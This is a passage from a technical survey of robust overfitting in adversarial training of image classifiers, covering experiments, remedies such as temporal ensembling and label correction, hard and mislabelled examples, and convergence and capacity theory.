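They then collected the perturbed training images that a network misclassified at epoch 60 and gave them to later versions of the same network. The later versions still classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly if the learning rate had not been dropped, but most of them correctly if it had. So the network memorises these perturbed images after the drop, and this ability did not transfer to test images.

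In a more direct experiment, non-robust features were added to the training images before adversarial training. After the learning rate was lowered, robust test accuracy fell further when the added features were stronger. The fall was much smaller if the learning rate was not lowered.

The most distinctive prediction concerns pairs of classes. If the network often mistook perturbed training cats for dogs before the drop, it should more often mistake perturbed test dogs for cats afterwards. Wang and colleagues found such a correlation, which grew steadily after the drop and stayed near zero when there was no drop. The table of the network's confusions between classes also became more symmetrical. I see no obvious reason to expect either result if robust overfitting were just a general loss of accuracy.

 

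Wang and colleagues found that robust overfitting increased with the attack radius used in training up to around 10/255 and then decreased. A weak attack adds few non-robust features that the network could memorise, which would explain why ordinary training, with a radius of zero, causes little of this overfitting. A very strong attack adds features that the network cannot fit even at a low learning rate.

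In the SVHN runs, overfitting began before any drop in the learning rate, which doesn't fit the simplest version of this account. The runs do fit if overfitting depends on a low learning rate and the drop is only the usual way of reaching it. Wang and colleagues note that gentler schedules delay robust overfitting but don't prevent it. Their account also doesn't distinguish between training images, although some contribute far more to the decline than others.

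### Remedies since 2020

Later methods have nearly eliminated the decline on small datasets. Wang and colleagues compared several of them on CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with each. The table gives the accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that has become the standard test.

| Training method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.51 | 42.31 |
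| Weight averaging | 49.89 | 43.83 |
| Weight averaging with distillation | 49.82 | 49.37 |
| Weight perturbation | 50.09 | 49.85 |
| ReBAT | 51.13 | 51.22 |

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses it for predictions. This improves the best checkpoint but cannot prevent the decline by itself, because the average eventually follows the deteriorating weights. Distillation adds smoothing by training the network partly on another network's class probabilities, which are less extreme than the labels. Weight perturbation alters both the images and the weights in the direction that raises the loss, so training favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm.

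ReBAT, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, uses a smaller drop in the learning rate and penalises differences between the network's predictions and those of its weight-averaged copy. When ReBAT was combined with CutMix, which pastes parts of one image into another, accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training rose from 50.22% with 200 epochs to 51.32% with 500.

The figure in the last column of the table is almost nine percentage points better with ReBAT than with PGD training, but the best checkpoint improves by less than four. Even without robust overfitting, the network misclassifies almost half of the test images under attack, so most of the remaining problem is not due to the decline late in training.

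### Training on generated images

Larger gains have come from more data, as the semi-supervised runs of 2020 suggested they might. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can supply practically unlimited new training images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses such images to examine how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data.

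Their best network trained on 500 million samples and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, with 93.68% on unperturbed images. About one sample in eight was a real CIFAR-10 image, so each real image must have appeared more than a thousand times on average, which would seem to allow plenty of opportunity for memorisation. The real images were not essential, however, since another network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%.

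To predict the effect of scale, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to the test loss of many networks. With N parameters, D training images and generated data of perfect quality, the formula is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while E remains. In the training runs used to derive these formulas, the networks trained on almost every image only once, so they had little chance to memorise one through repetition.

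A form of overfitting remained, however. With images from the lowest-quality generator, additional data stopped helping sooner, and Bartoldson and colleagues needed a more complicated formula to describe this. Presumably the networks were learning flaws that the generated images had in common, which more samples from the same generator would not correct.

The formulas predict that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. To find out why accuracy would level off, three researchers on the team looked at the 2,629 perturbed test images that fooled the best network. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy is 90.46%.

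Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the perturbed images invalid because the original label no longer fitted what the image showed. Excluding them raises the network's accuracy under attack to 79.49%. The three raters were a small sample from the same team, but if they are right, a radius of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, because a perturbation of that size can turn them into a picture of something else. The decision boundary should therefore pass within 8/255 of those images.

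### Robustness results in 2026

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, and the most robust ImageNet model reaches 62.12% at 4/255. Both models use MeanSparse, a 2024 technique that modifies a network's features after training. The newest model on the leaderboard also dates from 2024.

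The best checkpoints of 2020 had accuracies of 56.8% on CIFAR-10 and 37.3% on ImageNet at the same radii, under a weaker attack. Robust accuracy has improved considerably since then, but about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images are still misclassified or within 8/255 of the decision boundary. Robust models are also still less accurate on unperturbed images. Bunzel estimates that the robust CIFAR-10 models for this radius score an average of 7.6 percentage points lower on these images than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

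Newer architectures have not removed the gap between training and test performance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 models with ten architectures in *PRBench*, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Adversarial training improved robustness but had a larger generalisation error than methods that train on random perturbations. Robust overfitting, however, requires test performance to get worse during training, which a large gap at the end does not show by itself.

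Robust overfitting can occur even with large datasets, as the 2020 ImageNet runs show, at least when the network sees the same images repeatedly. It is harder to judge how far this applies to large pretrained models. Bartoldson and colleagues take the difficulty of CIFAR-10 as a warning that making such models robust may be impractical, but they trained only image classifiers, so their results are only indirect evidence about language models.

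Some theory suggests that a transformer can avoid the problem. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer vision transformer can fit its training data almost perfectly under attack and still have a small robust test error. The proof requires a suitable relationship between the perturbation radius and the signal-to-noise ratio, and the guarantee fails when the perturbations are too large.

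## Which training samples are memorised: random labels, noise and hard examples

When adversarial training continues past its best checkpoint, the network fits training images that it could not fit before, and new images become easier to attack. Researchers disagree about which training images cause this loss of robustness. They have blamed images with wrong labels, images that no longer match their labels after an attack, images that are hard for the network, and images that have become too easy for it.

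### Adversarial training on random labels

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) repeated the random-label experiment with adversarial training instead of ordinary training. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with labels drawn at random from the ten classes. The attack was ten-step PGD with a radius of 8/255.

With true labels, plain PGD training and TRADES both reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images, even under attack. With random labels, PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES again reached nearly 100%. The same difference appeared with other architectures, under ℓ2 perturbations, and on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, although TRADES fell short of 100% on SVHN. The table gives the percentage accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or other regularisation.

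| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, unperturbed | 99.73 | 99.80 |
| Training images under attack | 99.65 | 99.55 |
| Test images, unperturbed | 77.53 | 9.79 |
| Test images under attack | 37.47 | 0.15 |

For almost every training image, PGD finds no adversarial example within 8/255 in either network, which suggests that the images lie farther than that from the decision boundary. This holds even though the network trained on random labels has learned nothing about the classes. That network classifies 979 of the 10,000 test images correctly, about as many as guessing would, and only about 15 of them withstand the attack. So 98% of its correctly classified test images lie within 8/255 of the boundary, compared with 52% for the network trained on true labels. Large distances from the boundary on the training set therefore guarantee nothing about new images.

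TRADES could still fit random labels at a radius of 16/255, which implies that almost all pairs of CIFAR-10 training images differ by at least 32/255 in at least one pixel value. If two images were closer than that, their balls of radius 16/255 would overlap, and a network could not give them different labels throughout both balls. At a radius of 32/255, neither method came close to 100% training accuracy under attack, even with true labels.

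Dong, Xu and colleagues conclude that common regularisers do not significantly affect a network's ability to memorise random labels, but their own results are less clear. With both data augmentation and weight decay, TRADES reached only 69.62% training accuracy under attack on random labels, compared with 97.28% on true ones.

### Why PGD training fails on random labels

A lack of capacity cannot explain why PGD training fails, because TRADES succeeds with the same architecture. Larger networks, other optimisers and different learning rates did not help. PGD training converged at a perturbation radius of 1/255 but not at 2/255 or above.

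Dong, Xu and colleagues blame unstable gradients. Let L(θ) be the loss on an unperturbed image for weights θ, and J(θ) the largest loss within radius ε of it. Suppose that moving the image by a distance d changes the gradient of L with respect to the weights by at most K·d. The gradient of J is the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation, so it differs from the gradient of L by at most εK. For any two sets of weights, it follows that

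‖∇J(θ₁) − ∇J(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ + 2εK.

If the two sets of weights are close, the first term on the right is small, but 2εK stays the same. A tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to a different part of the ball, and the gradient then changes abruptly.

The inequality is only an upper bound, so it allows such jumps without proving they happen, but measurements suggest they do. When Dong, Xu and colleagues moved the initial weights slightly in a random direction, the gradient changed abruptly for PGD training and much more smoothly for TRADES. Gradients for the same data also changed direction more from one epoch to the next during PGD training than during TRADES.

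In TRADES, the loss on unperturbed images dominates early in training. For about the first 25 epochs, accuracy on unperturbed training images rose while accuracy under attack did not. TRADES therefore memorises the images first and their neighbourhoods later. To give PGD training the same head start, the researchers used the loss

(1 − γ) · L + γ · J

and gradually raised γ from 0 to 1. PGD training then fitted the random labels too. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because the objective at the end was the same one that had failed before.

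When only some of the labels were random, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with their share, until PGD training failed to converge at 80%. In the runs that converged, test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the wrong labels. In the failed run, correctly and wrongly labelled images produced gradients of almost the same size, so the useful gradients had no advantage over the misleading ones.

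Networks trained on random labels are also a hard test for measures meant to predict generalisation. One such measure is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants divided by the output margin. This ratio is roughly the inverse of the radius within which the Lipschitz bound guarantees robustness. A lower value did not reliably indicate a smaller gap between training and test robustness. Measures of this kind can even rate a network trained on random labels as simpler than one trained on true labels. Flatness of the loss with respect to the weights was a more reliable predictor.

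### Labels that are too certain

Robust overfitting also happens with true labels. Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute it to the usual practice of assigning a probability of 100% to one class. Some images naturally lie close to the decision boundary, and the network should be less confident about them after an attack. Once the learning rate drops, the network memorises their labels anyway.

Dong, Xu and colleagues give two pieces of evidence. First, robust overfitting does not occur at small perturbation radii, where a label is more likely to suit the whole ball around an image. Second, different networks tend to find the same images hard. When the training images were ranked by their loss under attack in two networks with different random seeds, the rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, meaning that they agreed on the order of about 92% of all pairs of images. For two different architectures,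 the coefficient was 0.78, or 89% of pairs. Difficulty under attack therefore depends heavily on the image, but this does not show that fitting the difficult images causes robust overfitting.

Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image. Every epoch updates it by

average ← 0.9 · average + 0.1 · current prediction,

and the loss includes a penalty on the squared difference between this average and the prediction for the perturbed image. If the network has long been unsure about an image, the penalty discourages it from suddenly becoming certain. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack in per cent, averaged over three runs.

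| Training method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.85 | 41.62 |
| PGD training with temporal ensembling | 50.37 | 49.36 |
| TRADES | 48.86 | 46.73 |
| TRADES with temporal ensembling | 49.40 | 48.77 |

On SVHN, temporal ensembling raised the final accuracy of PGD training from 38.24% to 50.61%. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, it finished at 49.62%, about the same as two existing methods that soften labels (49.73% and 49.83%). The success of these methods is only weak evidence for any one explanation, because several predict that preventing overconfidence on the training images will help.

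### Mislabelled images

Some training images have the wrong label. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues found several in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and proved that fitting them makes a classifier vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

In a simplified version of their theorem, the data fall into n balls of radius ρ. Each ball contains an equal share of the data and only one class, and each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training samples m satisfies

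m ≥ (n/η) · log(n/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every ball contains a mislabelled training sample. A classifier that fits the whole training set gives the wrong answer at that sample, and every other point in the ball is at most 2ρ away from it. An attack of size 2ρ therefore succeeds against any new input. With 100 balls, 1% wrong labels and δ = 0.05, this takes about 76,000 samples.

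The same argument applies to the correctly labelled training samples, which also lie within 2ρ of a mislabelled one. Fitting the training set here forces the decision boundary close to the samples, although people usually infer the opposite from convergence. The classifier may still get almost every unperturbed input right, since the wrongly classified regions can be tiny.

In experiments on MNIST, networks with zero training error became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as the share of wrong labels increased. Networks trained with adversarial training or TRADES failed to fit some mislabelled images and some unusual but correctly labelled ones. Sanyal and colleagues think this partly explains why robust networks do worse on unperturbed test images, because test sets contain similarly unusual images.

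This seems to conflict with the nearly perfect fit that Dong, Xu and colleagues found, but a network may leave such images unfitted at one stage of training and memorise them later. Regularisation and network size also affect how much it can fit.

Mislabelled images could do more damage in adversarial training, because the network learns the wrong label throughout a ball of radius ε. An attack of the same size can reach that ball from any image less than 2ε away. At ε = 8/255 this distance is 16/255, but the random-label experiment implies that training images are generally more than twice that far apart. If test images are about as far from training images, attacks on nearly all of them cannot reach the memorised balls, and memorisation must harm new images less directly, through patterns they share with the memorised ones.

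### Label noise from the attack itself

Adversarial training may create wrong labels even when the original ones are all correct. PGD can make a picture of a cat more ambiguous, but the training label remains "cat". Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat this mismatch as label noise. If the true probability that a perturbed image shows a cat is 90%, about 10% of the labels in a large set of such images are wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues judged some images invalid after an attack, which suggests that this can happen with perturbations of 8/255.

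Apart from sampling error, Dong, Liu and Shang's lower bound on the share of wrong labels is

(ε/2) · (1 − q) · σ/L − (ε²/4) · σ′.

The data quality q is the average true probability of the assigned labels before the attack. L limits how fast this probability can change with the input, while σ and σ′ are its smallest and largest curvature near the image. For small radii, the bound grows with the radius and with the ambiguity of the data. If every unperturbed image were unambiguous, q would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing. The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the true probabilities. A second version uses a trained network instead, which adds error terms.

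In the most informative experiment, Dong, Liu and Shang perturbed each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a second network on these fixed images without adversarial training. At a perturbation radius of 16/255, the second network clearly overfitted. It did not overfit when trained on the original images or on images with Gaussian noise, even though the noise was strong enough to produce a comparable test error.

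Overfitting can therefore occur without a new attack at every step and without the attack and the model adapting to each other, but random perturbations are not enough to cause it. The result fits the explanation by Wang, Li and colleagues equally well, because the fixed images would also contain non-robust features of other classes.

As the label-noise account predicts, robust overfitting also disappeared at small radii and with training images that an ensemble of networks classified very confidently.

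In ordinary training with many wrong labels, test error can fall, rise and then fall again as training continues. Dong, Liu and Shang found the same pattern in adversarial training. With a fixed learning rate, the robust test error of a fairly large network started to fall again after 1,000 epochs, far beyond the usual 200. In a medium-sized network the error rose and did not fall again, and in a small one it never rose. In large networks, robust overfitting may therefore be the rise that comes before a second fall.

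Dong, Liu and Shang correct the labels by mixing each one with the prediction of an adversarially trained network. They choose how much weight to give the prediction, and how much to flatten it, by minimising the loss on held-out images. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the fall in AutoAttack accuracy between the best and final checkpoints from 5.93 to 0.25 percentage points. A mixture with standard settings reduced it only to 2.43.

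*NoiLIn* (2021) takes the opposite approach and adds wrong labels, which also reduces robust overfitting, even when 40% or more of the labels are wrong. The two results may still be compatible. The network can memorise a wrong label that stays the same, but not labels that change during training, which on average act like softened labels. The harm would then come from repeatedly pushing the network towards certainty about the same image rather than from the number of wrong labels.

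### Hard images

Lee and Chung (2026) define hard images strictly in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and tested every network at its best checkpoint. They call a training image robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack, and learnable if all 60 classify it correctly under attack. The table gives the number of unlearnable images among the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

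| Architecture | Radius | Unlearnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8/255 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 5,217 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 8/255 | 1,697 |
| Wide ResNet, 34 layers | 8/255 | 1,559 |
| ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 642 |
| ResNet-18 | 2/255 | 38 |

Almost no images are unlearnable at 2/255, which is consistent with the absence of robust overfitting at small radii. The differences between architectures suggest that most unlearnable images are not mislabelled, since whether a label is wrong does not depend on the network. However, a large network might have memorised more of the wrong labels by its best checkpoint.

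Lee and Chung tested the role of the labels more directly. They randomly shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images, left the others correct and trained a ResNet-18 with PGD. It reached nearly 100% accuracy under attack on the images with shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy followed almost the same path as with the correct labels. When they shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images instead, test performance was much worse.

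It hardly matters whether hard images are labelled correctly. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that robust overfitting comes mainly from annotation errors. The network apparently cannot learn the pattern that connects a hard image to its class, so it memorises details specific to that image, and these work just as well for any label.

Lee and Chung also replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in subsets of CIFAR-10 with hard, unlearnable ones, and robust overfitting got worse as the share of unlearnable images increased. This is better evidence that hard images contribute to robust overfitting than the finding that the same images are hard for different networks.

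However, the number of hard images does not seem to determine the size of the decline. That number is 70% lower for the 34-layer Wide ResNet than for the ResNet-18, but in the experiments of Dong, Xu and colleagues with these two architectures, the loss of accuracy under PGD shrank only from 7.7 to 6.3 percentage points. The two papers used slightly different training settings, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large mismatch. A small number of hard images may be enough to cause most of the decline.

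### Images that have become easy

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, attribute robust overfitting to training images with a small loss and explicitly reject the view that those with a large loss cause it. They observed that training with a weak attack, which does not lead to robust overfitting, produces mainly small losses, while a strong attack produces a mixture of small and large ones.

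Yu and colleagues then removed different parts of the training data at a radius of 8/255. Robust overfitting was still severe when they removed the images that had a large loss at epoch 100, just before the decline. It disappeared when they excluded images with a small loss from the beginning. They conclude that the attack has become too weak for these images as the network has grown more robust, and that fitting them further is harmful.

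Removing images with a large loss takes particular images out of the training set, whereas the rule for small losses applies to each batch and excludes an image only while its loss is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.69, for example, the network would stop learning from a perturbed image once it gave the correct class a probability above one half, so it could not fit any image, easy or hard, with great confidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how closely a network should fit its training images than about which images are harmful.

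Yu and colleagues also separated the images whose loss was already small before the learning rate dropped from those whose loss became small afterwards. Most of the overfitting came from the second group. The network could not fit these images closely at the higher learning rate, so they probably include many of the harder ones. The same image can have a large loss at epoch 100 and a small one at epoch 150, which removes much of the apparent conflict with the hard-image explanation.

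These findings still partly conflict. If only the hardest images caused robust overfitting, removing the images with large losses at epoch 100 should have prevented it. Perhaps moderately hard images are enough to cause it. A better test would apply the small-loss rule first only to Lee and Chung's unlearnable images, and then only to the learnable ones.

Excluding images also wastes data, and adversarial training needs a lot of it. Yu and colleagues therefore propose keeping every image but raising the loss when it gets too small, either by rescaling it or by perturbing the weights. They report that both versions eliminate robust overfitting and improve robustness.

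### Forgotten test images

Lee and Chung also examined which test images lose their robustness. They attacked the best and final checkpoints of ResNet-18 networks with 20-step PGD, and called an image forgotten if only the best checkpoint classified it correctly. The table gives percentages of the CIFAR-10 test set, averaged over ten runs.

| Correct under attack | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
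| At both checkpoints | 34.36 | 40.24 |
| Only at the best checkpoint (forgotten) | 10.21 | 7.32 |
| Only at the final checkpoint | 3.30 | 3.72 |
| At neither checkpoint | 52.13 | 48.72 |

With PGD training, robust accuracy falls by 6.9 percentage points between the best checkpoint and the end of training. Almost a quarter of the test images that were robust at the best checkpoint are no longer robust at the end, but the net fall is smaller because other images become robust.

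Without an attack, the final network still classifies over 95% of the forgotten images correctly. Most of them are therefore still on the right side of the decision boundary, but the boundary used to be more than 8/255 away and is now closer than that, so an attack can cause the network to misclassify them.

### A theory of noise memorisation

Lee and Chung prove that a few unlearnable samples can cause this kind of damage in a simple model. Each input consists of several patches, one with a signal that determines the class and the others with random noise. Most training samples have a signal u that the network can use. A few have a different signal v, which the network cannot represent because the model keeps its weights orthogonal to v.

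If all the training samples contain u, adversarial training learns this signal, the gradients fade, and the robust test error tends to zero. If a few contain v, the network still learns u, but the loss on these unlearnable samples stays high and keeps producing gradients. The network can reduce this loss only through the noise patches, so its weights gradually align with the noise in at least one of these samples. An attacker can then add a small amount of the memorised noise to a new input to overpower the signal u. The robust test error stays at one half or above, up to a vanishing term, even on new samples that contain u. The number of unlearnable samples needed for this does not have to grow with the training set.

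The model assumes that attacks during training can change only the signal patch, while attacks at test time can change the whole input, so the network never trains against the noise attack that later fools it. Lee and Chung regard this restriction as an idealised setting in which the failure still occurs, but it also removes training that might stop the network from relying on noise. In practice, robust overfitting occurs even though the attacks in training and testing are the same.

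The theory also covers distillation from another network, the teacher. Let p be the probability that the teacher gives to the correct one of two classes, and z the student's output margin on the perturbed sample. The student's loss is

p · log(1 + e^(−z)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + e^z).

When p is close to 1, training is almost the same as with the ordinary label. When p = ½, the loss is lowest at z = 0, so the student can't reduce its loss by memorising noise to increase its margin. In this model, a teacher that is confident about unlearnable samples therefore causes robust overfitting, while an uncertain teacher prevents it.

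Experiments on CIFAR-10 support this prediction. Lee and Chung used five distillation methods to compare two teachers. One was very confident about the unlearnable images, with an average entropy of 0.059, and the other was uncertain, with an entropy of 1.882 out of a maximum of 2.303. Students of the confident teacher lost an average of 7.2 percentage points of robust accuracy after their peak and finished at 40.7% under AutoAttack, while students of the uncertain teacher lost 0.5 points and finished at 50.6%. The confident teacher was more robust than the uncertain one, at 66.1% against 57.7%.

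### Over-memorisation

Lin uses the term over-memorisation for what robust overfitting has in common with ordinary and catastrophic overfitting. Lin's emphasis on how strongly a network memorises fits the small-loss experiments and the success of softened labels better than an explanation based only on wrong labels does.

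## Theories of convergence and overfitting in adversarial training

Theorems by Li and Liang and by Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain why wide networks fit their training samples. In adversarial training, a network has to fit the whole ball of radius ε around each sample. Practical networks usually do, but they then become easier to attack on new images, and no single theory yet explains both facts.

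### Convergence when the samples keep moving

Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that each training step lowers the loss on a fixed training set by a fixed fraction. Their proof does not apply directly to adversarial training, because the perturbed images change after every step and the loss can jump when they do. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, therefore use online learning, the theory of repeated decisions against an opponent who may choose a new loss each round.

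Let W_t be the weights at step t and L_t(W) the loss of any weights W on the images perturbed at that step. Close to its initial weights, a wide network is almost linear in the weights, so L_t is almost convex. For any fixed comparison weights W* in the same neighbourhood,

L_t(W_t) − L_t(W*) ≤ ⟨ ∇L_t(W_t), W_t − W* ⟩,

up to a small error. A gradient step of size α also satisfies

‖W_{t+1} − W*‖² = ‖W_t − W*‖² − 2α⟨ ∇L_t(W_t), W_t − W* ⟩ + α²‖∇L_t(W_t)‖².

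Let B be the initial distance to W* and G the largest gradient length. Adding up T steps gives

average of L_t(W_t) ≤ average of L_t(W*) + B²/(2αT) + αG²/2.

The perturbations used at any step cannot raise the loss of W* more than the worst perturbations would, so the average of L_t(W*) is at most the robust loss of W*. With the best choice of α, the last two terms add up to BG/√T. The argument holds for any attack, even one whose perturbations change abruptly when the weights change.

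For a ReLU network with H hidden layers, Gao and colleagues prove that at some step the loss against the training attack comes within τ of the best robust loss in a neighbourhood of size R around the initial weights. The network needs a width of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ (and at least of order d² for d input dimensions), and training takes about R²H²/τ² steps. Halving τ therefore takes four times as many steps, whereas in ordinary training the number of steps grows only with log(1/τ). The proof also assumes that training projects the weights back into the neighbourhood after each step, which practitioners don't do.

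This is useful only if some weights in the neighbourhood have a low robust loss. For networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, Gao and colleagues assume that the NTK can represent a function close to the correct label throughout every ball. A wide enough network then has such weights near its starting point, and adversarial training reaches any target loss without projection. However, the required width is generally exponential in the input dimension d. For one activation function and a target loss τ, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues put it at (1/τ)^Ω(d) in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020), where Ω(d) means at least a constant times d. If that constant were 1, a target loss of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 would take 10³⁰⁷² neurons.

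### A width that is polynomial in the dimension

The exponential width comes from treating the robust classifier as an arbitrary function of d variables. Zhang and colleagues construct a much simpler one. For training samples xᵢ of length 1 with labels yᵢ, it is

f*(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ · q( ⟨xᵢ, x⟩ ),

where q is a polynomial in one variable. It should be close to 1 if x lies in the ball around xᵢ and close to 0 if x lies in the ball around any other sample.

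For vectors of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2⟨u, v⟩. A point in the ball around xᵢ therefore has an inner product with xᵢ of at least 1 − ε²/2. If the samples are at least δ apart, a point in another ball has an inner product of at most 1 − (δ − ε)²/2. The gap between these two values is δ(δ − 2ε)/2, and q has to fall from 1 to 0 within it. Zhang and colleagues call the training set γ-separable if δ(δ − 2ε) is at least γ, and show that a polynomial of degree

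(24/γ) · ln(48n/τ)

is accurate enough for n samples. The input dimension doesn't appear, because q only ever receives one number.

Zhang and colleagues also have to show that a network near its initial weights can approximate f*. Earlier proofs showed this for a fixed input, but an attacker can choose any input. They bound the probability of failure at a single input by about exp(−m^(1/3)) for width m, which is small enough to cover a fine grid of all possible inputs while keeping the width polynomial in d.

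The theorem covers ordinary ReLU units and standard adversarial training, without projection. If the network has one hidden layer and a width polynomial in d and (n/τ)^(1/γ), training reaches an average loss of at most τ against the attack used during training.

The bound is still exponential in 1/γ. Random inputs in their setting are about 1.22 apart, so γ is 1.38 for a radius of 0.05. With 50,000 samples and τ = 0.1, the degree of q is about 300. If the closest two samples are only 0.2 apart, γ falls to 0.02 and the degree rises to about 20,000. Zhang and colleagues point out that very few CIFAR-10 images are that close together, and that one can drop them from the training set and count them as errors. Even in the favourable case, their bound on the coefficients of q has more than 500 digits, so the theorem does not apply to networks of practical size.

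### What the convergence theorems imply about distance

Unlike the theorems about ordinary training, these results can give a lower bound on input distance. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the loss is |f(x) − y|, and the attack always finds the worst perturbation. If the average robust loss is below 1/n, the total is below 1, so the output is wrong by less than 1 everywhere in every ball. It keeps the correct sign there, and every training sample is more than ε from the decision boundary. (The theorems only allow perturbations along the sphere, so this is a distance within the sphere.)

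For 50,000 samples, the average loss has to be below 0.00002. The number of steps grows like 1/τ², so for τ = 0.00002 it is 2.5 billion times a factor that depends on R. With a weaker attack such as PGD, the theorems guarantee only a low loss against that attack, and closer boundary points may remain.

According to the theorems, adversarial training can reach almost zero robust training loss with any labels, as long as the samples are far enough apart. In practice, TRADES fits random labels, but plain PGD training, which is the kind the theorems cover, fails to do so at a perturbation radius of 2/255 or more. This is probably because real networks are much narrower than the theorems assume, and their weights leave the neighbourhood of their initial values, where the theorems hold.

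The function f* also shows why a robust fit need not generalise. At a new input that is at least δ − ε from every training sample, each of the n terms is at most τ/(3n), so f* is nearly zero and its sign is close to arbitrary. The theorems don't determine whether the trained network behaves like f* on new inputs.

### Capacity for fitting and for generalising

Fitting balls around training points takes more parameters than fitting the points alone. Gao and colleagues prove this using the VC dimension, the largest number of points that an architecture's networks can label in every possible way. An architecture that can fit any n sufficiently separated balls in d dimensions, with any labels, must have a VC dimension of at least order n · d. A four-layer network with about n parameters and a VC dimension of order n log n is enough to fit n points.

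A geometric argument explains the factor d. If d points in general position are packed into a tiny cluster, a hyperplane can split them in any way. Two separate balls of radius ε, one on each side of the hyperplane, can then contain the two groups, because a ball's surface is almost flat at that scale. A network that can fit any two balls can therefore label the d points in every possible way. With n/2 distant clusters, the same argument gives nd/2 such points.

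The same product appears in the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value at most random inputs of length 1. The probability that it deviates noticeably at n inputs, as it must to fit noisy labels, is of order exp(−nd/L²). An architecture with p parameters offers about e^p different functions, ignoring logarithms, so one of them can succeed only if p is at least of order nd/L². Hence

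L ≥ constant · √(nd/p).

For CIFAR-10, √(nd/p) is about 55 when the number of parameters p equals the number of samples n, and 1 when p equals n · d, where d is the input dimension. Von Berg and colleagues (2026) found the same threshold for classifiers. They used average input distance because a classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

These laws fit the finding of Rice and colleagues that wider networks are more robust at both the best checkpoint and the end of training. The laws cannot explain the decline in robustness between those two points, since the number of parameters doesn't change during training.

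*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) shows that a network with roughly n · d parameters can robustly fit n separated training samples of dimension d. Robust generalisation, however, can require a network whose size is exponential in d, even if a hyperplane separates the two classes.

Suppose a grid of points lies on a hyperplane, with the points more than 2ε apart, and each point is then moved slightly to one side or the other according to its label. The hyperplane classifies every point correctly, but a tiny perturbation can move any of them across it. A robust classifier must assign each point's label correctly throughout the ε-ball around it. The grid has exponentially many points and their labels can be arbitrary, so a network needs exponentially many parameters to represent all the labels. A training set contains only a few of these points, so it is easy to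 fit.

This result is a worst case over all separated data distributions, so it shows that a large gap between training and test robustness is possible. It doesn't imply that CIFAR-10 must have one, because photographs are much more regular than a grid with arbitrary labels.

### A Gaussian example of sample complexity

Even a linear classifier can generalise well on unperturbed data and badly under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues prove this for data drawn from two Gaussian distributions in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Each input is x = yθ + σg, where the label y is +1 or −1, θ is a fixed vector of length √d, and g is standard Gaussian noise.

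Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. A simple learner averages yᵢxᵢ over n training samples to get a weight vector w, and predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. With one sample, w = θ + 5g, where g is a standard Gaussian vector. On a new input, the margin y⟨w, x⟩ averages ‖θ‖² = 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the learner misclassifies fewer than one input in 10,000.

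An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ½ can lower the margin by ½‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The noise raises this sum to about 40,700, so the attack removes about 20,300 from a margin of 10,000 and almost always succeeds. If the classifier used θ as its weights, the attack would remove only 5,000 and almost never succeed.

The ℓ∞ distance from a sample to a linear boundary is its margin divided by ‖w‖₁, so one can compare this distance for training samples and new ones. The table gives approximate values calculated from this model.

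| Training samples | Distance of a training sample | Distance of a new sample | Error under attack at radius ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
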